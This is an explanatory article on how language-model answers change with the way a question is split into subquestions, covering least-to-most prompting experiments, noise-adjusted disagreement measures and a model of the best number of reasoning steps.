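# How Language-Model Answers Depend on the Way a Question Is Decomposed

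## What it means for an answer to depend on the decomposition

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, and people use them mainly to answer questions. A user can ask a model a hard question directly, or split it into smaller questions (*subquestions*), collect the model's replies (*sub-answers*) and combine them. A *decomposition* is a set of subquestions whose answers should settle the original question, together with the order of the subquestions and the links between them.

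Splitting is a natural approach to *multi-hop questions*, whose answers require chaining two or more facts. Bottman and Richardson (2026), in *Operads for compositional reasoning in LLMs*, trace its popularity to research on *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes in one continuous output before it answers. An answer that follows a chain of thought still counts as a *direct answer*, because the model received the whole question and no subquestions from outside. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling of LLMs*, class chain of thought as implicit decomposition, since the model decides how finely to split the problem and how to solve each part. So a current reasoning model has often done some splitting on its own before it gives a direct answer.

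### Three stages, and the choices in each

Producing a *decomposed answer* takes three stages. A person or a model writes the subquestions, a model answers them, and the last stage, *recomposition*, turns the sub-answers into an answer to the original question.

Bottman and Richardson split the question "Who was First Lady when World War II ended?" into three linked ones: when did the war end, who was President at that time, and who was that person's wife? Each sub-answer fills a blank in the next subquestion. Recomposition is trivial here because the last sub-answer answers the original question.

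Suppose the first sub-answer is "1945". The next subquestion, "Who was President in 1945?", then has two correct answers, because Franklin Roosevelt held office until he died in April and Harry Truman held it afterwards. A model that picks Roosevelt will go on to name Eleanor Roosevelt without stating anything false along the way. If the first sub-answer is "September 1945", only Truman fits, and the final answer is Bess Truman. The question is split the same way in both cases, and only the amount of detail passed from one step to the next differs. Bottman and Richardson suggest giving each blank a type, such as time, place or person, but this doesn't help much because "1945" and "September 1945" are both times.

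A coarser split avoids the problem. If the first subquestion is "Who was President when World War II ended?", the model handles the date within a single call, and the date is never reduced to a bare year. Each of the two links in the chain can be cut or left whole, which gives $2^{3-1} = 4$ versions of the question, counting the undivided one. Bottman and Richardson put all four to Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from 2024, to illustrate what they call operadic consistency (agreement among such versions). The model answered "Bess Truman" on the three split versions and "Eleanor Roosevelt" on the undivided one. A single example from one small model doesn't show how common such disagreement is.

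The choices in writing a decomposition include granularity (how finely to split the question), the order of the subquestions, and their content. In the First Lady chain, the order is fixed because nobody can ask about the President before having a date. For other questions, the order is optional. To find how long the Titanic took to sink after striking the iceberg, one can ask for the two times in either order or in parallel. The choice of content is subtler. Replacing "First Lady" with "the President's wife" works for Truman but fails for James Buchanan, a bachelor whose niece filled the role.

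Decompositions also differ in who writes them. Yang and colleagues distinguish decompositions that people write in advance from those that a model writes while answering, with a hybrid in which people supply the outline and the model fills it in. Changing the author tends to change other things about the decomposition too. *DRIFT* (2025), which describes a system for turning informal mathematics into formal statements, reports that GPT-4.1 wrote 6.27 subqueries on average and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote 5.06 when decomposing the same three benchmarks, so a comparison of those two authors is also a comparison of two granularities.

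At the answering stage, the main choice is what the model sees alongside each subquestion. A model given only "Who was President in 1945?" cannot tell which part of 1945 matters, but it could work that out if it also saw the original question. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try both kinds of arrangement. In one condition, the model gets the full list of subquestions in a single call. In another, it gets each subquestion in a separate call, without the original question or the other steps.

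Recomposition needs a rule for combining the sub-answers. The rule can be to copy the last sub-answer, as in the First Lady chain, or to compute something from several, as in the Titanic subtraction. It can also be another model call, possibly to a different model. One setting in *The Structure-Content Trade-off in Knowledge Graph Retrieval* (2025) uses a model with 32 billion parameters to write the subquestions, one with 7 billion to answer them, and one with 13 billion to give the final answer.

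### The answer as a function

Write $M$ for the model, $q$ for the original question and $d$ for the decomposition. For the First Lady chain, with subquestions $q_1, q_2, q_3$ and sub-answers $s_1, s_2, s_3$,

$$s_1 = M(q_1), \qquad s_2 = M(q_2[s_1]), \qquad s_3 = M(q_3[s_2]),$$

where $q_2[s_1]$ is the second subquestion with the first sub-answer in its blank. The final answer is $A = F(M, q, d)$, here equal to $s_3$, and the direct answer is the case in which $d$ is empty. *Decomposition dependence* is the extent to which $A$ changes when $d$ changes and everything else stays put.

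"Everything else" includes the execution settings $h$ and the random draw $\varepsilon$, which this notation omits. The settings determine what context each call shows and how recomposition works. The random draw matters because most models choose their words partly at random. The fuller expression, $A = F(M, q, d; h, \varepsilon)$, helps in interpreting experiments. Madhwal and colleagues fix one hand-checked decomposition per question and vary how the model executes it, so their two split conditions differ in $h$ but not in $d$. They conclude that "LLM outputs strongly depend on the question decomposition", but their evidence concerns whether and how the model follows a supplied decomposition. It doesn't measure how much the answers would change if someone swapped one good decomposition for another.

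The formula also shows why early sub-answers matter so much, because $s_1$ feeds into everything after it. *Operadic consistency* (Bottman, Liu and Richardson, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.3 70B. The original question was how many players can play the game based on the show that "Steven the Sword Fighter" is part of. The model's answer to the first subquestion, which asked for the show, was "Sixteenth episode". That answer filled the blank in the next subquestion, and the final answer was "No multiplayer", where the reference answer was seven. Checking whether each sub-answer was true would have caught this error but not "1945", which is true but too vague for the next step.

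### Changed averages and changed answers

Decomposition dependence can mean that average accuracy changes, or that the answers to individual questions change. These can come apart completely. Here are invented counts for one model that answers 100 questions under two decompositions, A and B:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **A right** | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| **A wrong** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
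| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Accuracy is 70% under both decompositions, but on 40 questions one decomposition led to the right answer and the other to a wrong one. Equal totals therefore don't show that the decomposition made no difference. The answers may also differ on the ten questions that were wrong under both, since the two wrong answers needn't be the same.

Accuracy limits how often two decompositions can lead to different answers. If each question has a single right answer and both decompositions reach accuracy $p$, they can disagree on at most a share $2(1-p)$ of the questions (for $p$ of one half or more). This limit is 60% at an accuracy of 70% and 10% at an accuracy of 95%. Some of the agreement among very accurate models therefore follows from their accuracy alone.

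A published result resembles the invented table, except that it compares direct answers with decomposed ones. On MuSiQue, a benchmark of multi-hop questions, Madhwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 answered 53.9% correctly when asked directly, and 0.4 percentage points more when given the list of subquestions. Even among their most accurate models, agreement between direct and decomposed answers on that benchmark reached only 59.7%.

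Counting disagreements also requires a rule for when two answers are the same. Madhwal and colleagues have another language model judge this, while Bottman and colleagues use word overlap on some benchmarks. In one of Bottman and colleagues' examples, a model asked whom Vivien Leigh was married to gave both of her husbands in a single string, and whether that agrees with "Laurence Olivier" depends on the scoring rule.

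Individual answers matter for amplification, a training procedure in which an overseer splits questions, has a model answer the parts, combines the results and trains the model on the combined answers. If a combined answer varies with the split, the overseer's choice of split affects what the model learns, even when average accuracy is the same for every split.

### Other reasons for a changed answer

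Suppose a model answers "Eleanor Roosevelt" under one decomposition and "Bess Truman" under another. Before attributing the difference to the decomposition, one should check whether the model's answer stays the same when each decomposition is run again.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise in a benchmark score into *prediction noise*, which arises because a model gives different answers to the same question, and *data noise*, which arises from the choice of questions in the benchmark. When two models answer the same questions, prediction noise is typically larger. Wang considers fixing the random seed or reducing the randomness brittle because it works only for the exact same model. Averaging over repeated runs and comparing scores question by question are sounder methods. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models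 with accuracy near 50% must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable when only their single-run totals are compared. With question-by-question comparison and averaging, 2 to 4 points are enough. Wang's figures are for pairs of models, but the same statistics apply to one model under two decompositions.

The size of the noise relative to a prompt's effect depends heavily on what one measures. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 runs of each. Differences between prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, and variation between identical runs accounted for 11%. For the number of ideas, the figures were 4% for prompts and 34% for identical runs. These percentages won't carry over to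 factual questions, which leave less room for variety, but a difference between single runs of two prompts may still be noise.

Wording is harder to deal with, because changing a decomposition always changes some of the words. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, paraphrased the questions of six benchmarks and found that the scores of 34 models fell, although the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. They always took the model's most probable answer, so sampling can't explain the drop. Rewording also changes individual labels. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label work tasks as exposed to automation or not, then repeated the labeling with three rewordings of the instructions. The new labels matched the original ones on 84% to 89% of 1,000 tasks. If two decompositions give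 different labels on 12% of tasks, the change in wording alone may therefore explain the difference.

Prompts that split a question often contain extra help. In the study by Madhwal and colleagues, the prompt that lists all the subquestions also includes a few worked examples, while the direct prompt has only instructions. Any gain over the direct prompt could come from the examples, the list, or both.

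Decomposition may also change an answer because the model does more computation. Yang and colleagues cite theoretical work according to which intermediate text can by itself widen the range of problems that a network with a fixed number of layers can solve. A decomposed answer usually involves more text. Madhwal and colleagues tested procedures that obtain both a direct and a decomposed answer and compare them, and these used between 5.6 and 5.9 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as a direct answer alone. It is fairer to compare a decomposition that uses three calls with another method that also gets three calls, and Bottman and colleagues include such a comparison.

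Finally, the subquestions may omit part of the original question or add requirements to it. Bottman and colleagues give the example "What mythology is the city where Eutychides was born in a part of?" The supplied decomposition first asks for the city, which the model correctly gives as Sicyon, and then asks "What is Sicyon a part of?" The model answered Corinthia, which is reasonable because the second subquestion doesn't mention mythology. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026), which concerns a model that scores generated outputs by answering subquestions about them, reports that excessive splitting can introduce requirements with no basis in the original prompt.

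Madhwal and colleagues guard against this by checking by hand that, for every decomposition, correct sub-answers lead to the correct final answer. This is a good standard, but the First Lady chain shows how easily a decomposition can seem to meet it. The chain's three subquestions look equivalent to the original question, but they are equivalent only if the first sub-answer is precise enough.

### Correcting for noise

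Sampling noise is simple to correct for. A researcher can run the model several times under decomposition A and record how often two runs give the same answer to the same question, then record how often a run under A agrees with a run under B. The first rate minus the second is the disagreement beyond ordinary variation between runs. If repeated runs agree 86% of the time and runs across decompositions agree 71% of the time, the raw disagreement is 29%, but only 15 points of it go beyond what reruns would produce.

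This can mislead if one decomposition is noisier than the other. Suppose that on the First Lady question A yields "Bess Truman" in 60% of runs and "Eleanor Roosevelt" in 40%, while B always yields "Bess Truman". Two runs under A agree with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, and a run under A agrees with one under B with probability 0.60. The difference is *minus* 8 points, even though the decomposition plainly matters. Averaging the rerun agreement of both decompositions fixes this:

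$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}(r_{AA} + r_{BB}) - r_{AB},$$

where $r_{AA}$ and $r_{BB}$ are the agreement rates of repeated runs and $r_{AB}$ is the rate across decompositions. In the example, $E = 0.76 - 0.60 = 0.16$. If $p_A(a)$ and $p_B(a)$ are the probabilities of answer $a$ under the two decompositions, and two answers either match or don't, then for each question

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \bigl(p_A(a) - p_B(a)\bigr)^2,$$

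which can't be negative and is zero exactly when the two decompositions give every answer with the same probability. (An estimate from a handful of runs can still dip below zero by chance.)

Work on paraphrases offers a precedent for this kind of subtraction. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that responses to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.821 across 42 models, while responses to paraphrases of it averaged 0.781, so rewording lowered similarity by only 0.04. Those figures measure how close open-ended texts are in meaning, which is a looser standard than whether they give the same answer.

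Subtracting rerun noise does not remove the effect of wording. To remove that too, one can paraphrase the subquestions of A without changing the split, use the agreement between the paraphrased versions as the baseline in place of $r_{AA}$, and do the same for B. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) measures such agreement by treating each rewording as a human rater and computing Krippendorff's alpha, a standard index of inter-rater agreement that corrects for chance. Chance matters most for yes-or-no questions, where two runs that guess at random will still agree half the time. Subtraction cannot remove the effect of worked examples or extra computation, so the experimenter has to equalise these before running anything.

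## Least-to-most prompting and the choice of subproblems

In least-to-most prompting, a model first lists the subquestions of a problem, from easier to harder, and then answers them in order with its earlier answers in the prompt. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues introduced the method in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) and took the name from educational psychology, where it refers to teaching a skill through a progressive series of prompts. Their main experiments used code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family. The scores are outdated, but the experiments are still worth studying because several of them keep most of the prompt fixed and change only how the problem is divided.

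### How the method works

The simplest task in the paper is to join the last letters of the words in a list. For "think, machine, learning", the answer is "keg". The method uses two prompts, each with one or more worked examples. With the first prompt, the model breaks the list into "think", then "think, machine", then "think, machine, learning". Each sublist extends the one before it, and the last is the full list, so the model doesn't need a separate step to combine the answers.

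The second prompt contains solved sublists. The solution for "think, machine" joins the last letters, "k" and "e", into "ke". The solution for "think, machine, learning" starts from that answer and adds "g", the last letter of "learning", to get "keg". For a new list, the model receives one sublist at a time, together with its own answers to the shorter ones. A list of twelve words takes eleven calls, the first on two words and the last on all twelve.

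The chain-of-thought prompt uses the same two lists, but its solution for three words starts afresh. It finds "k", "e" and "g" and joins all three at once. Write $\ell_k$ for the last letter of word $k$ and $\Vert$ for joining strings. Least-to-most prompting computes

$$s_k = s_{k-1} \,\Vert\, \ell_k, \qquad s_1 = \ell_1,$$

with one new letter per step, while the chain of thought computes $\ell_1 \Vert \ell_2 \Vert \dots \Vert \ell_n$ in a single step at the end.

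Zhou and colleagues tried both on 500 random lists of each length. These are the percentages correct:

| Words in the list | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chain of thought, 2 examples | 84.2 | 69.2 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 31.8 |
| Chain of thought, 8 examples | 91.0 | 79.8 | 56.8 | 46.8 | 38.4 |
| Least-to-most, 2 examples | 94.0 | 88.4 | 83.0 | 76.4 | 74.0 |

A prompt that gave only lists and answers, with no intermediate steps, scored zero at every length. At length 12, the two-example prompts differed in accuracy by 42 points, so they gave different answers for at least 42% of the lists.

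The eight-example row is a control for the extra text in a least-to-most prompt, which has to demonstrate how to split a problem as well as how to solve it. Zhou and colleagues added examples to the chain-of-thought prompt, which raised its accuracy at length 12 to 37.4% with four examples and 38.4% with eight. The eight-example prompt was more than four times as long as the least-to-most prompt and still scored 36 points lower. The comparison does not control for the number of calls, however, because the paper reports no results on this task for sampling a chain of thought a dozen times and taking the most common answer.

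The model could nearly always find the last letters but had trouble joining them, and the split helped with the joining. In one chain-of-thought failure, the model correctly listed the last letters of "pattern, vote, afterwards, solemn" as n, e, s, n but joined them into "ness". Least-to-most prompting failed in a similar way, but less often. Of 20 such failures at length 12 that Zhou and colleagues examined, 19 involved a mistake in joining and one a wrong last letter. The cumulative split replaces one join of twelve letters with a series of joins that each add a single letter.

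A model can also keep a running answer within one output. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026), which uses the same task to study problems with more and more reasoning steps, gives an example in which the model writes out the string so far after each of ten words. That chain of thought has the cumulative structure of least-to-most prompting without the separate calls. Zhou and colleagues compared a method that had both separate calls and a running answer with a chain of thought that had neither, so their 42-point difference reflects the combined effect of both changes.

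The benefit also depended on the model, since a good split doesn't help much if the model can't carry out the individual steps. With four examples at length 12, text-davinci-002 went from 14% with chain of thought to 66% with least-to-most prompting (on 100 lists), while the older code-davinci-001 went from 0% to 0.1%. Even at length 4, code-davinci-001 reached only 19.6% with least-to-most prompting.

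### Commands with a grammar

The largest gain came on SCAN, a benchmark in which a model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions (here, one jump and three looks). In its *length split*, the test commands translate into longer action sequences than the training commands do. Zhou and colleagues gave the model 14 examples of translated commands instead of training it.

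Both methods used these 14 examples. Least-to-most prompting added a second prompt with eight examples of how to split a command. For example, "look around right thrice and walk" becomes "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk". The model translates these in order and then assembles the full translation. On the length split, code-davinci-002 got 99.7% right with least-to-most prompting, 16.2% with chain of thought, and 16.7% with neither. Switching from chain of thought to least-to-most prompting raised text-davinci-002 from 0% to 76% (on 100 commands) and code-davinci-001 from 0% to 60.7%.

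This comparison is better controlled than the one on last letters because the translation examples were the same, though least-to-most prompting again used more calls. The people who wrote the prompts also contributed a lot to the 99.7% result. They chose translation examples that cover every element of the command language, and their splitting examples show how its grammar works, so the model was applying a split that they had already worked out.

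The model failed on only 13 commands in the test set. In six, it misinterpreted "twice" or "thrice" when it followed "around". In the other seven, it treated "after" as "and". In one of those seven, it translated both halves of the command correctly but recombined them in the wrong order.

### Word problems and reading passages

On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems in words, the gain was small. Zhou and colleagues gave code-davinci-002 a single worked example, about two girls with apples, that takes two steps to solve. The least-to-most version first lists the two subquestions and then answers them. The chain-of-thought version is the same text without the list. Here the model wrote the subquestions and the solutions in one pass, so the two methods differ less than they did on last letters. The accuracy depended on how many steps the problem needed:

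| Steps in the expected solution | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chain of thought (%) | 76.68 | 67.29 | 59.39 | 39.07 | 60.87 |
| Least-to-most (%) | 74.53 | 68.91 | 59.73 | 45.23 | 62.39 |

The overall difference of 1.5 points is about 20 problems in a test set of roughly 1,300. Treating the two runs as independent samples gives a standard error of about 1.9 points for the difference, so it could easily be noise. The published totals don't allow a question-by-question comparison, so the share of individual answers that changed could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 77%. The six-point gain on problems with five or more steps is more convincing, and it fits the pattern from the other tasks, where splitting helped most on problems longer than the examples. Least-to-most prompting did slightly worse on two-step problems, which match the example in length.

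A second GSM8K experiment casts more doubt on the overall gain. Zhou and colleagues wrote better prompts for both methods, using several examples from the benchmark's training set. Chain of thought then scored 68.61% and least-to-most prompting 68.01%. They point out that most test problems in this setting needed no more steps than the examples did, so least-to-most prompting would do little to improve accuracy.

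In an earlier version of the paper, one of the four examples in the improved chain-of-thought prompt stopped one step early and gave the answer as 17 instead of 3. Chain of thought scored 62.77% with that prompt, more than five points behind least-to-most prompting. Correcting the example removed least-to-most prompting's lead.

How a script extracts the final answer can matter even more. With the one-example prompt, least-to-most prompting used a follow-up request for the final answer. Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested a similar step in *Decomposed Prompting*. They had a model extract the answer from a finished chain of thought instead of using a simple text pattern, which raised GSM8K accuracy from 36% to 50.6% on 300 problems. They used a different model, and Zhou and colleagues applied the same post-processing to all their methods, so the follow-up request may not have had nearly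 as large an effect. Still, a difference of 1.5 points is small compared with the gain from answer extraction alone in Khot and Trivedi's test.

The gains were much larger on the numerical questions of DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Accuracy rose from 59.56% with chain of thought to 73.42% with least-to-most prompting on passages about American football, and from 74.77% to 82.45% on the other passages. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because most DROP problems are trivial to split. For example, one passage lists the members of several religious groups in a city, and the question asks how many more Mormons there were than Muslims. With chain of thought, the model mistook the number of Jewish adherents, 25,000, for the number of Muslims. When it answered "How many Muslims were there?" as a separate subquestion, it found the right figure, 12,000.

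The DROP comparison has a weakness that the SCAN comparison avoids, because the least-to-most prompts had five or six examples of splitting a problem and three of solving one, while the chain-of-thought prompts had three examples in total. On football passages, chain of thought also scored below the 62.73% achieved by a prompt with no reasoning steps, so it may have been a weak baseline.

### Finding the split

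Zhou and colleagues list as a limitation that decomposition prompts usually don't carry over from one domain to another. Examples of how to split a mathematics problem don't help a model split "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which requires finding out when Aristotle lived and when laptops were invented. Each kind of question therefore needs new examples.

Splitting a problem into subproblems can be difficult within a single domain too. Zhou and colleagues report that when they supplied a correct decomposition by hand, the model could solve nearly every GSM8K problem it had previously failed. They don't find this surprising, since breaking a problem into subproblems one can solve essentially solves it.

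This observation suggests that the model failed on GSM8K mainly because it split problems badly, and that it could handle the pieces. But the observation is reported without a count, and a person who writes a decomposition for a problem the model has just failed can keep the model's mistake in mind. A hand-written list of subquestions also gives the model most of the plan for a solution, so the resulting accuracy should not be credited to the model alone.

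Zhou and colleagues examined 20 failures of least-to-most prompting on DROP and found that only four came from bad decompositions. In 13 others, the model gave a wrong answer to a reasonable subquestion, and in the remaining three, the benchmark's own answer was wrong. In one of the bad decompositions, the only subquestion was a rewording of the original question.

### Two correct splits of one task

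Khot and colleagues also compared one way of splitting a question with another. In their method, a model writes the subquestions one at a time, after seeing the earlier answers, and sends each to a *handler*, which is a separate prompt or program for that kind of subquestion. A handler can split its subquestion further. For instance, text-davinci-002 had trouble naming the fourth letter of a word, so the handler for that subquestion first listed the letters with their positions and then picked the right one.

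Khot and colleagues tried two ways of producing the subquestions for a letter-joining task. In one, the model writes a single template, "What is the last letter in ...?", and a program fills in each word. In the other, the model writes out the question for each word itself, so it can skip or repeat a word. The two methods had identical scores.

This is only weak evidence that the choice of split doesn't matter. When nothing goes wrong, both schemes send the same questions to the same handlers, and they differ only in whether a program or the model produces the list of questions. The method was also close to 100% correct on this task, which leaves little room for answers to differ.

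Their comparison on reversing a list is more informative, because the subquestions really do differ. One scheme cuts the list in half, reverses each half, and joins the reversed halves in the opposite order. The other sets aside the first item, reverses the rest, and puts the first item at the end:

$$\mathrm{rev}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \mathrm{rev}(x_2,\dots,x_n)\,\Vert\,x_1.$$

Both decompositions are correct in principle for every list, but going item by item was more accurate on longer lists. Khot and colleagues note that it needs more model calls.

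They describe the number of calls as growing with $\log n$ for halving and with $n$ for item-by-item reversal. The logarithm fits the depth of nesting better than the total number of calls, since the halving scheme calls itself on both halves. Their prompts stop splitting once a list has fewer than four items, so reversing a list of ten takes seven runs of the procedure with halving and eight when going item by item. Three of the runs with halving involve splitting and rejoining a list, compared with seven of the item-by-item runs.

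If every split and join carried the same risk of error, halving should therefore have won. The likely reason it didn't is that its steps are harder. To halve a list, the model has to count the items, divide by two, round down, and find where to cut, whereas going item by item only requires removing the first item each time. The number of steps affects how errors build up, but counting steps isn't enough to rank two ways of splitting a problem when they use different kinds of steps.

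Reversal thus shows clearly that a model's answer can depend on which of two valid decompositions is used. But it is a toy task, and the model tested was weak even at the time. Khot and colleagues chose davinci-001 for their reversal experiments because the newer davinci-002 could already solve the task.

They describe a further comparison, on questions about fictional films and awards, as coarse versus fine decomposition. Both versions use the same subquestions, such as who was born in 1910, which films those people produced, and which awards the films won. In the coarse version one handler answers all of them, while the fine version uses three handlers, each with examples of one type of subquestion. The fine version did marginally better. Since $d$ is the same and only the handlers differ, the gain comes from better-matched examples.

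### Sentences that don't split into independent parts

A SCAN command can be split into phrases that mean the same thing in any command. For example, "walk twice" always means walking two steps. In *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022) explain why this doesn't work for more realistic sentences. Their main benchmark, CFQ, requires a model to translate English questions about films and people into database queries.

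They give three reasons. The sentences have a richer grammar, with pronouns, passives and nested clauses, so a few examples can't show how to split them. The queries use more than 50 types and relations from the database, too many to fit into one prompt. And the translation of a phrase depends on its surroundings. In "a art director and editor of M0", where M0 stands for a named film, "a art director" becomes the condition that an unknown person art-directed M0. In "a art director that M1 and M2 employed", it becomes the condition that an unknown person has the profession of art director. The phrase therefore can't be translated on its own, just as "Who was President in 1945?" can't be answered without the original question.

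Drozdov and colleagues' solution, dynamic least-to-most prompting, splits a sentence according to its syntax. A series of prompts has the model find the subclauses, noun phrases and verb phrases, which together form a tree. From the tree, the method builds a sequence of simpler sentences, such as "What was directed by M3" and "What was produced by an art director", that lead up to the original one. Each is a complete sentence, so it has enough context to be translated. The model then translates them in order, with the earlier translations in the prompt.

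Dynamic least-to-most prompting averaged 95.0% across the three standard CFQ test sets, compared with 90.9% for the best earlier system, which had trained on the full data. On 500 sentences from one of the sets, code-davinci-002 scored 80.8% with plain examples, 87.2% with chain of thought, and 94.4% with dynamic least-to-most prompting.

The seven-point gain over chain of thought doesn't isolate the effect of the split. Drozdov and colleagues also used the syntax tree to choose 4 to 35 relevant examples for each sentence from a pool of 1,000, while chain of thought got 15 examples chosen for their similar vocabulary. However, chain of thought had the benefit of a vote over 16 outputs. The main comparison doesn't test the older, phrase-by-phrase split, so the argument that realistic sentences need a different split rests on the examples above. Drozdov and colleagues had no reference trees,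 so they didn't measure how often the model's syntax trees were correct, but they inspected some by hand and found them satisfactory.

### What a known correct split leaves untested

Unlike most hard questions, list reversal, last letters and SCAN can each be decomposed by a rule, stated in advance, that splits every instance correctly. For lists the rule is a short recursion, and for SCAN it follows from the 20 grammar rules that generate the commands. A grammar also generates the sentences in CFQ, though recovering the structure from a sentence takes more work. Zhou and colleagues attribute their exceptional results on last letters and SCAN to the relatively straightforward decomposition of those tasks.

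This makes the experiments easy to interpret, since a wrong answer must come from misapplying the rule, a wrong sub-answer or a failure to combine the parts. But the large gains also come from tasks where the hardest part of decomposition was already done. The question of whether a hospital should close its maternity ward can be split by cost, patient safety or the alternatives within driving distance, and no grammar determines which of these splits is complete. We can't infer from a 99.7% score on SCAN how much the answer to such a question would vary with the split, or which answer would be better.

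### Later models

Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before they answer, which has changed the baseline for judging decomposition prompts. *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (2025) repeats the advice to give such models plain prompts, and cites OpenAI's comparison of them to a senior colleague who can work out the details of a task. If a model already splits the problem well in its own reasoning, a supplied list of subquestions may add nothing or may lead to a worse split.

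*CODE-DITING* (2025) studies models that judge whether a piece of code does what it should. Small reasoning models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters did best with the simplest prompt, and more elaborate prompts often lowered their accuracy. The paper concludes that reasoning models have internalised the ability to reason and need no external steps. That is a broad conclusion to draw from two small models on one kind of task. A prompt that describes a procedure for judging code is also quite different from a set of subquestions answered in turn.

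Direct evidence on least-to-most prompting is scarcer, partly because evaluations of reasoning models often compare other prompts. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), for example, tests direct questions and chain of thought with and without examples. In *Select-Then-Decompose*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) study how the decomposition method, the type of task and the choice of models affect accuracy and cost. They then build a system that picks a method for each task and verifies the result. Such a system makes sense only if the best way to decompose a problem varies from task to task. In their tests, no competing method was both cheaper and more accurate.

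Long inputs still cause trouble for recent models, even on simple tasks. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026), GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to look up an item in a sequence, using the last item as the query. With letters, all three were above 88% correct on sequences of 32 items, but at 100 items they were only sure to reach at least 65%. With numbers, all were below 50% at 32 items and below 10% at 100. The experiment didn't test splitting the sequences, and looking up an item is a different task from joining last letters. Still, the results suggest that the problem least-to-most prompting addressed in 2022, accuracy that falls as the input grows beyond the examples, remains but now appears at longer inputs.

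## How many steps to split a question into

Splitting a question more finely makes each step easier, but it also adds steps that can go wrong. Let $p$ be a model's accuracy on each step and $n$ the number of steps. If steps fail independently and one wrong sub-answer ruins the final answer, the final answer is right with probability $p^n$. Here are some invented rates:

| Steps | Accuracy per step | Final answer right |
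|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 88% | 77% |
| 4 | 95% | 81% |
| 8 | 97% | 78% |

Splitting a question into four steps gives more accurate answers than splitting it into eight, even though each of the eight steps is easier. Doubling the number of steps improves accuracy only if it cuts the error rate per step by more than about half. Going from two steps to four does this, cutting the rate from 12% to 5%. Going from four to eight cuts it only to 3%, and the eight steps would each need to be 97.5% accurate to match the four.

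Independence is a poor assumption for many questions, because a model that misreads the original question may make related mistakes in several steps. Mistakes then cluster on some questions. If the mistakes in all eight steps fell on the same 3% of questions, 97% of the final answers would be right. If no question had more than one mistake, only 76% would be right. For four steps the range is 80% to 95%, so the accuracy of the steps alone doesn't determine which split is better.

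The assumption that one wrong sub-answer makes the final answer wrong also doesn't always hold. A model that misdates Aristotle by fifty years will still conclude that he didn't use a laptop. Conversely, the sub-answer "1945" in the First Lady chain is true but can lead to the wrong person.

In *Is a Question Decomposition Unit All We Need?* (2022), Patel, Mishra and colleagues manually split 50 questions from each of eight datasets and gave the subquestions to GPT-3 and to smaller models based on RoBERTa, an older language model. Splitting improved GPT-3's scores by about 24% on average. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, and SVAMP, a set of math word problems, they found no direct relation between the improvement and the number of subquestions, which ranged from two to five. Most of the remaining errors came from a wrong sub-answer that carried through to the end of the chain.

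But Patel and colleagues usually matched the number of subquestions to the number of operations a question required, so the questions with five subquestions were different from those with two. The 50 questions were also spread over four groups, leaving only about a dozen in each. We can't tell from this result whether splitting the same question more finely would have helped.

### A theory of the best depth

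The table above uses an assumed rate at which steps get easier. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) try to derive that rate in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* They treat answering a question as choosing among $N$ possible answers, and a chain of thought as a series of smaller choices. For example, a model can pick one of 4,096 answers by first choosing one of 64 groups and then one of the 64 answers in that group.

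Their central claim is that the error in a choice among $m$ options grows as a power of $m$:

$$E \propto m^{2/d} D^{-1/d},$$

where $D$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the *intrinsic dimension* of the inputs, roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary. The exponent $2/d$ combines two effects of equal size. With more options, each option has fewer training examples, so a new input tends to lie farther from the nearest example with the same answer. The options also crowd closer together, so the model's output has to change more sharply from one input to the next, and the same distance does more harm.

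For a chain of $n$ steps with $m_1, \dots, m_n$ options, the total error is at most the sum of the errors of the steps:

$$E_{\text{chain}} \le c\,D^{-1/d} \sum_{k=1}^{n} m_k^{2/d}, \qquad m_1 m_2 \cdots m_n = N,$$

where $c$ is a constant. Adding the errors in this way doesn't require independence. The sum is smallest when every step has the same number of options, and the best number of options and of steps are then

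$$m^* = e^{d/2}, \qquad n^* = \frac{2}{d}\ln N.$$

Take $N = 4{,}096$ and $d = 4$, so that each step contributes $\sqrt{m}$ to the sum:

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Options per step | 4,096 | 64 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Relative error | 64 | 16 | 12 | 11.3 | 12 | 17 |

Under the formula, the optimal number of steps is 4.2, though anything between three and six does about equally well. Most of the benefit comes from splitting the question into two steps, but an uneven split loses much of it. If the first step has two options and the second has 2,048, the relative error is 46.7, compared with 16 when both steps have the same number of options.

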